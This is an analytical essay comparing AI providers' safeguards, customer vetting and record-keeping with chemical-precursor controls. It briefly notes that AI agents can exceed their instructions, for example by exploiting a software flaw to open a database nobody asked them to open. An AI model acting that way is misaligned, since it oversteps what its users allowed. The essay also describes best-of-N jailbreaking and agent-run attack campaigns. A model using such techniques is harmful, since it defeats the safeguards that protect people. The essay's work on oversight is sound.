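Providers create some of these differences on purpose. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex before the API, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* explains that API deployments require different safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's thresholds for acting against accounts over suspicious cybersecurity work also vary by product. Developers who use the API can change when the model must ask a user to confirm a risky action on a computer.

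Other intended differences rely on information that is easier to gather in an app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes parental controls and reminders for teenagers to take a break from long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes further limits on sexual content and gore for users the company believes are under 18. A provider can estimate a user's age from an account and its history, but through an API it may see only requests from a developer's server.

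Safety behaviour can differ between channels by accident when a provider changes something for another reason. The app and the API may run different versions of the model. An app usually adds hidden instructions about tone and format, and it may search the web or send a question to a different model without telling the user. The provider may also update one channel before the other.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the app's hidden instructions. The API's consistency fell to nearly the app's level, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count gaps in either direction.) Changing how much randomness the model used made no significant difference to accuracy. The circulating instructions may be incomplete or out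 of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both channels ran exactly the same model. Still, the test shows that researchers can't rely on an API's settings to recreate the app.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a difference between channels is deliberate. Lipphardt and colleagues say they can't determine whether the gaps they measured come from deliberate policy, technical constraints or something else. The study of the injured user also doesn't show whether Anthropic told its app to ask about safety or whether the habit came from instructions to be conversational. The provider can find out by switching its own instructions and filters on and off one at a time. It should do this for any difference that affects safety, then either justify the difference or remove it. If the gap is accidental, users may have lost a protection that nobody decided to take away.

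### Testing each channel separately

A safety test result from one channel doesn't apply to another. Chemical regulators rarely face this problem. Pure acetone is the same substance whether it comes from the manufacturer or a small distributor, so a laboratory can test a sample without knowing how the buyer got it. Someone testing a model has to record the channel, the exact version, the date and whether features such as web search were on. They also have to repeat each question, because a single answer may not be typical.

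Many scores that companies publish don't describe any channel. OpenAI ran its main safety and jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards it uses in its products. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.) This is a sensible way to measure what the model's own training achieves, and the results should usually be worse than what customers experience. But parents can't use them to predict how ChatGPT will treat a child, and developers can't use them to predict what the API will block. The results are more relevant to deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since the download wouldn't include the outer safeguards. For that decision, a tester would also have to check what happens after someone retrains the model.

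Even a government tester may not get the version that customers will use. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

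The consumer app is also harder to test than the API. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate entering questions into the web pages, but failed and entered them by hand. The Stanford team did automate its tests, but limited itself to 150 questions every three hours and warned that providers' terms may forbid automated testing. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an automated connection that behaves as much like the chat app as possible. A regulator could ask for the same connection and check a sample of its results against the public app.

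Such a connection still wouldn't capture every user's experience, because an app can remember earlier conversations and test accounts usually start empty. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 volunteers give psychological questionnaires to chatbots they already used, and reported correlations between the chatbots' answers and the volunteers' own. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result suggests testers should try accounts with a history as well as new ones.

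Developers who build on an API need to test their finished product. The homework-help website's instructions, or a filter it adds, could strengthen or weaken the model's safeguards. The provider's tests of its own app and of the plain API wouldn't cover this product.

### Fairness and disclosure

Lipphardt and colleagues object that hidden differences between channels are unfair. Using an API usually takes programming skill and costs money for each request. If its answers are less restricted, people with skills and money get fuller information than students and others who rely on a free web page. These users couldn't make an informed choice of channel because neither Google nor OpenAI had disclosed that its content policies worked differently in the API and on the web page. The researchers want policymakers to require such disclosure.

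The claim about unequal information depends on the moderation results, where the human judges saw very little difference. The Stanford study supports it better, since app users received less accurate answers on average. But a less restricted channel isn't always an advantage. In the test with the injured user, it was the API that never asked whether the person was safe.

A provider can reply that an API is a component and that developers add their own safeguards. The homework website knows its users are children and can block topics that a general chat app allows. A tool for emergency doctors may need to discuss overdoses in detail, and the chat app's warnings would get in the way. Applying the app's rules to both products would make the doctors' tool less useful, and the homework site would still need stricter limits.

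This reply is convincing for safeguards that protect the user, because the developer often knows the users better and has a commercial reason to look after them. It is much weaker for safeguards against misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can open a developer account, write a short program and add no safeguards, so the provider has to run its own checks on API traffic for that kind of danger, as OpenAI does for biology. The reply also depends on developers adding protections, and none of these studies measured whether they do. Lee and colleagues point out that API answers often reach the public through software that the model's provider doesn't observe.

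The reply also doesn't justify secrecy, because developers can only fill gaps they know about. Someone who sees a question about a user's safety in the chat app and then builds on the API might assume that API users will get the same question. Providers do have a reason to withhold details that could help attackers, as OpenAI did in its public account of GPT-5's safeguards. But they could disclose which protections each channel includes without revealing how to defeat them. For example, they could tell a developer building a crisis-support service that callers may not get a safety question through the API, without giving the exact score at which a classifier blocks an answer.

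## Checking who the buyer is

Even a provider that can see and block a request often can't tell from the wording whether the person has a good reason for making it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code. That request could come from a programmer repairing the code or an intruder attacking it. Chemical sellers have the same difficulty with fertiliser orders, so they look at the customer as well as the order.

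Banks developed this kind of check, known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending it to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train large models. US cloud companies then had no duty to verify who was renting it. The proposal would have set a threshold of computing use to cover the developers of the most powerful models and spare other customers. Such a threshold doesn't help much with finished models, because someone can misuse one with very little computing power. Model providers have to use other criteria to decide whom to check, such as which abilities the customer wants.

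### The chemical seller's check

American law requires a firm to identify the other party to any regulated sale of a listed chemical. The DEA's *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023), a one-page notice to the trade, explains how. If the buyer is a business, the seller must verify that it exists and appears to be valid. The notice suggests checking its licence, searching for it online, looking at its social media and confirming its location. If the buyer is an individual or pays cash, the seller needs at least a signature, a driving licence and one other form of identification. For exports, the seller must make a good-faith inquiry using public sources such as foreign trade directories.

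The seller also has to learn what the customer normally buys, or it won't recognise a suspiciously large order. A paint factory and a school laboratory may both buy acetone, but a tanker load would be strange only for the school.

The DEA warns that registration is not proof of good conduct. The agency judges a firm's application and premises when it registers the firm, but the firm may since have changed owners, hired a dishonest manager or taken on a new customer. A seller who only looks up the registration number hasn't checked the order itself.

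### Taminco's unverified customers

Taminco US, of Allentown, Pennsylvania, made methylamine, a List I chemical needed for one method of making methamphetamine. It held DEA registrations to manufacture, distribute, import and export listed chemicals. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Taminco US, Inc* (2015), the company sold about 47 shipments to customers in Mexico between October 2007 and June 2010, through an agent there who was not an employee. The agent supplied the customers' names and addresses, but Taminco didn't check whether the customers existed, whether their businesses were genuine or what they wanted the chemical for.

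The criminal case covered six loads of about 16,800 kg each, shipped from February to June 2010, three for each of two Mexican customers. Taminco had clear warnings about one of these customers. In March, Mexican authorities stopped five loads on their way to it. They eventually let two across the border and held them there, while the other three stayed in Laredo, Texas. In May, a business associate of Taminco's agent took those three from the freight company. Taminco didn't find out where they were or tell the DEA that they were missing. In about June, it began shipping to the same customer again, and Mexican authorities stopped about six more loads.

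Some of the missing chemical turned up in Arizona. In August 2011, DEA agents found wrappers from Taminco drums in an abandoned house in San Luis. That December, border officers in Nogales stopped someone trying to truck five drums into Mexico, and in April 2012 agents found six more in a Nogales self-storage unit. All eleven drums came from the three loads taken from Laredo. A load usually held 96 drums, so the authorities recovered about 4% of what had disappeared.

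Taminco pleaded guilty to six counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Allentown Company Sentenced For Violating Procedures Related To Chemical Shipments* lists a criminal fine of $650,000, forfeiture of $210,374 and a civil fine of $475,000. The forfeiture equaled what customers had paid for the six loads, and the penalties totaled over six times that amount. Taminco also agreed to stricter compliance terms, and in return the DEA took no action against its registrations.

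Taminco relied on an agent whose job was to sell the product, and it had nobody else confirm what he reported. The failure took more than a year to come to light, through searches and seizures far from the company. Taminco could have discovered it much sooner, and at little cost, by asking for proof of delivery. An AI provider that lets a sales partner vet customers takes a similar risk unless it checks some of them itself.

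### Breivik's farm company

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a car bomb in Oslo's government quarter and a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The bomb's main ingredient was fertiliser, which he had bought through his company, Breivik Geofarm. He had founded the company in 2009 (NewsinEnglish.no, 2011). In his online manifesto, he wrote that he had set up such a business "to create a credible cover" for his purchases.

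The official inquiry, by the 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), or 22 July Commission, confirms that he used the company as cover. It also shows how quickly he made the company look like a working farm:

| Date in 2011 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The company's registered line of business changes to growing vegetables |
| 6 April | Breivik signs a lease on a farm and applies to the register of agricultural producers |
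| 19 April | The producer register enters the company |
| 27 April | The company becomes a customer of Felleskjøpet, a farm supplier |
| 4 May | The company buys six tonnes of fertiliser from Felleskjøpet |

Norway's limits on who could buy this kind of fertiliser took effect only in November 2011, so Felleskjøpet had no rule to apply. But Breivik might well have passed the check that Norwegian officials proposed afterwards. *Vurdering av regulering og kontroll med tilgang til ammoniumnitrat* (2012), a report by Norway's civil protection directorate (DSB), sets out a plan under which a new customer would have to come in person, show a passport or driving licence and prove a professional need. A farmer could prove this with a written lease, and a gardening business could use its company registration. Breivik had both documents, and he had bought the fertiliser under his own name.

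The size of his order wouldn't have raised suspicion either. DSB notes that deliveries to individual users range from one to 500 tonnes, so six tonnes was a small order for a farm.

Breivik also got past people who did ask questions. In December 2010 he ordered three kilograms of a food preservative from an Oslo pharmacy. The order was so unusual that the pharmacy had to check its procedures and suppliers before placing it. He said he needed it to preserve elk meat for a hunting party, and the pharmacy believed him, although the hunting season was well over. The owner of the farm looked him up before renting it to him, and found a registered company and tax records that seemed in order. The owner did wonder why his tenant cared so much about dry storage for fertiliser.

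Investigators linked 112 purchases to the attacks. They could trace most of the payments because Breivik generally used his own accounts and cards. Checking identity therefore makes a later investigation easier, but it doesn't stop a person with no record who is willing to use his real name.

The commission thought permits would probably work best. An official would decide whether a buyer needed the chemical, and the seller would only have to check the permit. DSB rejected permits for fertiliser because Norway had 44,450 registered farm businesses, and it judged that the cost of processing and renewing so many applications would outweigh the benefit. It recommended that inspectors prioritise new buyers instead. Covering the windows was one of the first things Breivik did on the farm, and he lived there for 82 days before the attacks, so an inspector would have had time to visit.

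### From an ordinary account to organisation verification

AI companies have far more customers than Norway has farms, and they check most of those customers very lightly. The email address and payment card behind an ordinary account don't show who the user is, where they work or what they intend to do with the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a further step for API customers, called organisation verification, which it required for some of its more advanced models. Despite the name, it was originally mainly a check on a person. Someone acting for the organisation had to show a government identity document from a country where OpenAI offered its API. That gave OpenAI someone to pursue if something went wrong, but an identity document doesn't show what the organisation does or why it wants the model.

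### Trusted access for cybersecurity

A trusted access programme gives vetted users access to model capabilities that the provider refuses to others. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company hoped to let security professionals work with fewer interruptions from its safeguards. Members still had to follow its usage policies, which prohibit stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

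By July, individual applicants had to pass a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and checks on signals such as the health of their device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI used the identity company Persona for this. Anyone who didn't complete the process could still use ChatGPT with its standard safeguards.

On 10 August, OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier removed the outer safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself could still refuse them. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and to do more advanced work, such as showing that a flaw is exploitable.

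Red access allows far more than Blue. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, including requests for ways to bypass a login or gain extra control of a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. These requests were unusually risky, so the results don't measure how useful Blue is for routine work such as reviewing code or analysing malware. They show that most of the additional risk comes with Red, where stricter vetting is easier to justify.

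OpenAI also tightened account security by requiring individual members to sign in with a hardware key, a small physical device. The requirement was due to begin on 1 September 2026, and existing members had until 1 October to comply. The key holds a secret that is very hard to copy or to steal through a fake login page. As Biometric Update explains, this control is separate from the identity check. The identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it more likely that the same person is using it later.

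Organisations go through a different process, in which they may have to describe their cybersecurity work, the tasks they want to do and the workspace they plan to use. OpenAI can ask for further evidence, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once approved, an organisation has to switch Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects, and it can't use the access in products for its own customers. Security firms that want to do that need a separate partner arrangement. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

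### Biology access and Anthropic's partners

OpenAI offers its trusted access for biology only to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for their organisation. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. A reviewer can check a request against that mission, so a cancer institute that suddenly wanted help with crop diseases would have to explain why.

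Under the biology terms, OpenAI also asks the customer to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access. The customer must name someone to oversee the programme and must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. False information in the application is a material breach of the contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund.

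The table compares the main routes into OpenAI's programmes.

| Route | Identity | Employer or institution | Purpose | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Government ID | Not a listed requirement | Considered in the review | Hardware key required |
| Daybreak Blue, organisation | OpenAI may ask for evidence | The organisation and its security work | The tasks it wants to do | Separate set-up for organisations |
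| Daybreak Red, organisation | Stronger verification than Blue | The organisation and its security work | Authorised testing and research | Stricter access controls than Blue |
| Biology research | Must be verifiable | Affiliation and authority to apply | Must fit the institution's mission | Customer confirms its internal controls |

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is to restrict its Mythos models to approved partners. OpenAI similarly limits who can use its Cyber models, but it also relaxes the safeguards on its general models for people it has vetted. Relaxing safeguards lets a defender keep using a familiar model, but the provider has to make sure that only the right accounts get the relaxed version.

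### Identity or purpose

Identity is easier to check than purpose, because a passport either belongs to the applicant or doesn't. Checking identity also lets a provider exclude someone it has caught before, unless that person can return under another name. But the provider mainly cares what the user will do, and an identity document doesn't show that.

Purpose is more relevant but much easier to lie about. A chemical seller can compare the stated purpose with the quantity ordered, and would have reason to question a greenhouse that ordered fertiliser for a thousand hectares. AI providers can seldom make such a simple comparison. Someone who claims to be testing their own company's network may send the same requests as someone attacking it.

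A provider can still ask for evidence that a third party could confirm. A penetration tester, who looks for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission, should have a written agreement with the owner. The provider could call the owner on a published number instead of one the applicant supplied. Checking every job this way would be slow and could expose confidential work, so it makes more sense for Red than for Blue. For lower-risk abilities, verifying the applicant's identity and monitoring them after approval is probably enough.

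### Individuals, small firms and foreign researchers

In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could get either Daybreak tier, Blue or Red. By November, it was limiting Red to approved organisations, apart from a few individuals with exceptional access. Blue had also become less useful to people who wanted the latest models. It still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra kept their standard safeguards unless the user had Red.

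Providers have good reasons to prefer organisations. A company has assets that a court can seize and a reputation to protect, and it can assign a second person to monitor how staff use the model. But approving an organisation also means trusting people the provider has never met. Taminco, an established and registered company, shipped chemicals to customers without verifying that they existed. An individual with a hardware key is in some ways easier to hold responsible, because the provider knows whose account it is.

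The direct burden on an individual is fairly small. Applicants for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a hardware key and proof of identity. They also give up password sign-in and ordinary account recovery, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account. Exclusion from Red is a much greater burden for an independent researcher who finds and reports serious software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from leading models, and researchers without an employer to apply for them are the least able to get around this.

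Foreign researchers may have trouble even when they belong to an organisation. A genuine two-person security firm in Nairobi may not appear in any of the records that a reviewer in San Francisco knows how to search. American chemical exporters face the same problem when they look up a buyer in a trade directory, since a new or small firm may not be listed. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That is a reasonable way to ration access, but it favours a company with thousands of clients over someone who protects one rural hospital.

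A provider could reduce these disadvantages without lowering its standard of proof. For example, it could accept a reference from a university or a national cybersecurity agency, or let an independent researcher use Red under the supervision of an approved organisation. It could also publish the number of applications it refuses, by country and size of organisation, so that outsiders could see whether genuine researchers are being turned away. Each of these measures takes staff time, and the reliability of a reference depends on the person who gives it. But refusing a genuine researcher also does harm, because a flaw they couldn't investigate stays open for an attacker to find.

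### How a false approval comes to light

An identity check can fail even when every document is genuine, because a person with a clean record could apply honestly and then pass the model's answers to someone else. The provider might notice if several supposedly unrelated members used the same device or payment card, but it probably wouldn't notice if the applicant emailed the answers to someone.

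Affiliation checks can miss a buyer who falsely claims a connection to a real institution. Fierce Pharma's *Merck KGaA unit avoids DOJ prosecution after exposing scheme to divert drugs* describes how a buyer named Yu obtained biochemical products from MilliporeSigma. According to the US Department of Justice, he falsely suggested that he was connected with a biology laboratory at a large Florida university, which helped him get more than $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits. The goods went to the university's stockroom, where an accomplice diverted them to Yu, who repackaged them and shipped them to China. Checking that the university and delivery address were real would have revealed nothing wrong, but asking the head of the laboratory might have revealed the deception. MilliporeSigma itself eventually exposed the scheme.

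OpenAI's requirement that biology applicants have authority to apply is meant to address this gap, but it will work only if someone other than the applicant confirms that authority. An email from a university address isn't enough, because a student or stockroom worker may have one. The provider could ask the department head to confirm the applicant's authority, and ask again when their role changes or the project ends.

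A false purpose is most likely to show up later, when the user's requests stop matching the application. It may also show up in how recently the customer set up or changed its business. Breivik's company changed its line of business less than seven weeks before it bought the fertiliser. A provider could look for similar signs, such as a security firm's website that was registered last week, and start that customer on a lower tier. Many honest firms are also new, so this would be a reason to delay access to the most dangerous abilities, not to refuse the customer.

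A hardware key protects an account from a remote thief, but not from misuse by the account's owner or a colleague who borrows the key. The customer is better placed than the provider to notice such misuse, because it knows who has left the company or moved to another project. OpenAI relies on that knowledge when it requires biology customers to report misuse within 24 hours. But Taminco also had a legal duty to report its missing drums, and it failed to do so. To guard against a similar failure, a provider could occasionally ask a customer for a list of people who should have access and compare it with the accounts in use.

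## Keeping records and spotting suspicious use

A seller vets a customer before the first sale. After that, it has to judge the customer by what they order, which requires a record of earlier orders.

### Records of chemical sales

In the EU, a business that sells a category 1 or category 2 precursor must document the sale. The records list the substance, the quantity, the supplier and the buyer, and the buyer normally declares in writing what the chemical is for. The business must keep these records for at least three years from the end of the calendar year of the sale, so it must keep records of a January 2026 sale until at least the end of 2029. Inspectors can ask to see them. American law requires businesses to keep records of listed chemicals for two years.

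These periods are long because diversion can take a long time to discover. The first traces of Taminco's missing drums turned up more than a year after the drums disappeared. If the law had let Taminco destroy its records after a month, the records could have been gone before anyone knew to check them.

Chemical buyers can't negotiate an exemption from these records, however large or respectable they are, but large AI customers can often negotiate zero data retention. Members of the public who use the same AI provider's app don't have that option, so the provider may have the fullest records on its lowest-paying users.

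### Signs of a suspicious order

The DEA's manual for chemical handlers lists many smaller warning signs besides unusual quantities, payments and deliveries. A customer may want to pay cash, insist on collecting the goods in person, or name a freight company as the final recipient. The stated use may not fit the customer's line of business, or the business may be too small to need the amount ordered.

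None of these signs proves wrongdoing, because a small firm may have won a large contract and some honest people prefer cash. The seller is supposed to ask questions and compare the answers with what it already knows about the customer.

In two cases decided by the DEA, companies had warning signs in their own records and did little about them. Both companies distributed opioid painkillers, not precursors, but the rule is similar to the one for precursors. An order for a controlled medicine is suspicious if its size or frequency is unusual, or if it departs substantially from the customer's normal pattern.

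Southwood Pharmaceuticals, a Californian distributor, began selling large amounts of the painkiller hydrocodone to internet pharmacies, which ordered far more than its other customers did. In 2006 DEA officials explained to the company why such pharmacies were probably breaking the law, but it kept supplying some of them. The DEA revoked its registration in 2007. A simple comparison of the pharmacies' orders with those of the company's older customers would have shown the problem.

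Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio distributor, had software that put orders on hold if they were unusually large, unusually frequent or out of pattern. But employees released many of these orders without properly investigating them, and sometimes reduced or deleted an order so that it no longer exceeded the limit. The DEA revoked the company's registration in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision two years later. The software had worked reasonably well. The weak point was the review of its alerts, because the reviewers' employer earned money when they let an order through.

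### Patterns across requests and accounts

Some warning signs in chemical sales have close equivalents in AI use, such as twenty accounts sharing one payment card or a two-person firm suddenly running thousands of automated tasks overnight. But quantity is a poor guide to danger in AI use, and how a series of requests fits together is usually better evidence.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is routine for people who maintain computer systems, but together they could be the early stages of an attack.

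Other patterns involve repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each version separately might block 299 and miss the 300th, but a system that analyses them together can detect the attempt long before it succeeds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites these attacks as one reason for keeping records, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests.

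AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder. In September 2026, Anthropic documented an operation targeting about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody intends any harm, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database that the user never asked them to open.

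A system can detect these patterns only if it keeps some record of earlier requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). That record could be the full text, a summary or only a score. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-retention agreements, to enforce its usage policy. Those results are the closest thing in AI to a chemical seller's ledger, which lists what the seller shipped but not what the buyer did with it. But a score is much less informative than the text. If the classifier found nothing wrong with a request, a reviewer can't reread it in light of a later one.

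### The dispute over retention in 2026

Anthropic decided that its most capable models, which it designates as Covered Models, were too dangerous to offer without records. From 9 June 2026 it kept prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, but not people on Anthropic's consumer plans, whose conversations the company already kept. These organisations could keep zero data retention for older models, and those that bought directly from Anthropic could switch retention on for only part of their work.

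Under the policy, no Anthropic employee could read the records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

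In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many customers did find the rule difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated firms often have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, reports on drug safety or information that could move a share price. A firm that lets another company store such data may also have to notify its own clients and rewrite its contracts.

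On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for these customers called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In the zero-retention version, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the automated system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account.

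Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. Alerts go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises.

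Anthropic still holds that detection requires someone to store the data for a meaningful period, but it now accepts that the customer can store it. The June rule still applies to zero-retention organisations that haven't been told they are eligible for the new arrangement.

### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI, customer's storage | OpenAI, OpenAI's storage | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
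|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the records? | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | On infrastructure the customer controls | With OpenAI, encrypted | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who controls the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, in the design previewed in August | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who gets the alerts? | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
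| Can the provider's staff read flagged content? | Yes, a few approved reviewers | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the customer shares it or the law requires it | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for staff to review, because the law requires it to report them.

Both replacements are now in use, though neither is open to everyone. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic's replacement had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's service still to come. In Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Each alert is a "Safety Case", which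 contains no prompts or answers. Customers can feed it into their existing security software.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, and its developer documentation now lists both versions among its data controls. A customer that wants the zero-retention version must get approval and set up its own storage. The other version, Private Retention, uses OpenAI's storage and is partly a fallback. OpenAI reserves the right to stop a particular customer from using a given model with zero data retention, with advance written notice. It would then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that OpenAI staff can't read unless the law requires it.

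OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer, for developers who haven't negotiated different terms. Thirty days is a small fraction of the time European chemical firms must keep their records, and it would be too short to investigate an attack discovered six months later. An attacker could also spread a project over several months so that no 30-day window contains more than one step.

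Still, a provider would have difficulty justifying keeping prompts for three years. An invoice for acetone reveals little about the buyer, while a hospital's prompts may contain patients' medical histories. A thief who broke into the archive would get all of them. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the text after a month or so and keep the account details, dates and classifier results for several years. Investigators could then see which accounts had raised concerns, though not what the users had written.

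### Why most flags are false

Storing records makes it possible to look for patterns, but when misuse is rare, even a good detector flags far more innocent accounts than guilty ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts will be malicious.

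If checking a flag takes half an hour, the whole batch will take about 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 30 people. The provider could close every flagged account without checking, but that would cut off about 110 innocent users for each malicious one.

On a vetted channel with 20,000 accounts, the same detector would produce about 20 false flags, which one person could check in a day or two. This is a strong practical reason to concentrate human review on the channels with the most dangerous abilities.

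Flags in the vetted channel aren't necessarily more accurate, though. If 1 in 100,000 of these accounts is also malicious, the channel will probably contain no malicious accounts, and nearly every flag will be false. The share of correct flags rises only if misuse is more common there, which could happen if the channel's special abilities attract determined attackers who get past the vetting. With 10 malicious accounts among the 20,000, the detector would catch nine and raise the same 20 false flags, so almost a third of its flags would be right.

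The error rate may also be higher in a vetted channel, because people join a cybersecurity programme to do work that looks like an attack. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 0.1%, the reviewers would have about 1,000 false flags to check. To reduce that number, the provider would have to use what it learned during vetting, for example by comparing a tester's targets with the networks the tester has permission to attack.

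The same arithmetic explains why one suspicious request is weak evidence but a series of them can be strong. Suppose that 20% of a malicious user's requests trigger a mild warning, but only 2% of a harmless user's do. A single warning multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by ten, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If five requests in a row trigger warnings, and each is independent evidence, the odds become roughly even. A provider that discards each request and its result can't combine warnings in this way.

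The warnings are rarely independent. A novelist writing about a hacker may trigger all five for the same innocent reason. A reviewer who can read the conversations will see this quickly, but may miss it with only the five scores.

If a provider counted flags alone, almost any business that builds a popular product on its API would look suspicious. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 1,000. The provider can judge these businesses better by measuring flags as a share of traffic and looking at each end user separately.

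### When the customer is the problem

Under both new designs, the customer has to investigate alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff this work itself. A large bank can do this well because it already monitors its employees and its security team is allowed to see the data. Its staff also know whether a strange request came from an authorised test, while reviewers at the AI company would have to ask.

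The arrangement also works well if someone has stolen an employee's login details, because the customer is then the victim and has good reason to act quickly. It is less dependable if an employee is responsible for the misuse, particularly in a small firm where that employee might also be the one reading the alerts.

If the organisation itself is the attacker, an alert sent only to the customer does more harm than good, because it reveals that the system noticed something and might help the attacker work out what to avoid next time. Breivik, for example, ran a farm company that existed to make his purchases look normal, so an alert sent to the company would have gone to him.

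The Masters case suggests a more common problem, in which the customer isn't malicious but would prefer not to find anything. Most companies make no money from an employee's misuse, so they are mainly tempted to save on staff time. A software firm that builds a product on the model is closer to Masters' position, because its alerts are about its own paying customers.

OpenAI's design handles this better, at least in theory. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can suspend a customer that does nothing about them. Because it wouldn't have seen the content, it could sometimes suspend an honest firm, but the firm can appeal by sharing the relevant records. A refusal to share them wouldn't prove guilt, since a law firm might be barred from handing over its clients' documents.

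OpenAI can also block a single end user using a safety identifier, a code that the developer attaches to each user's requests, and it warns developers that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. In severe cases, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models, then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. It must first give written notice, however, and a guilty customer could use the warning to stop or move elsewhere.

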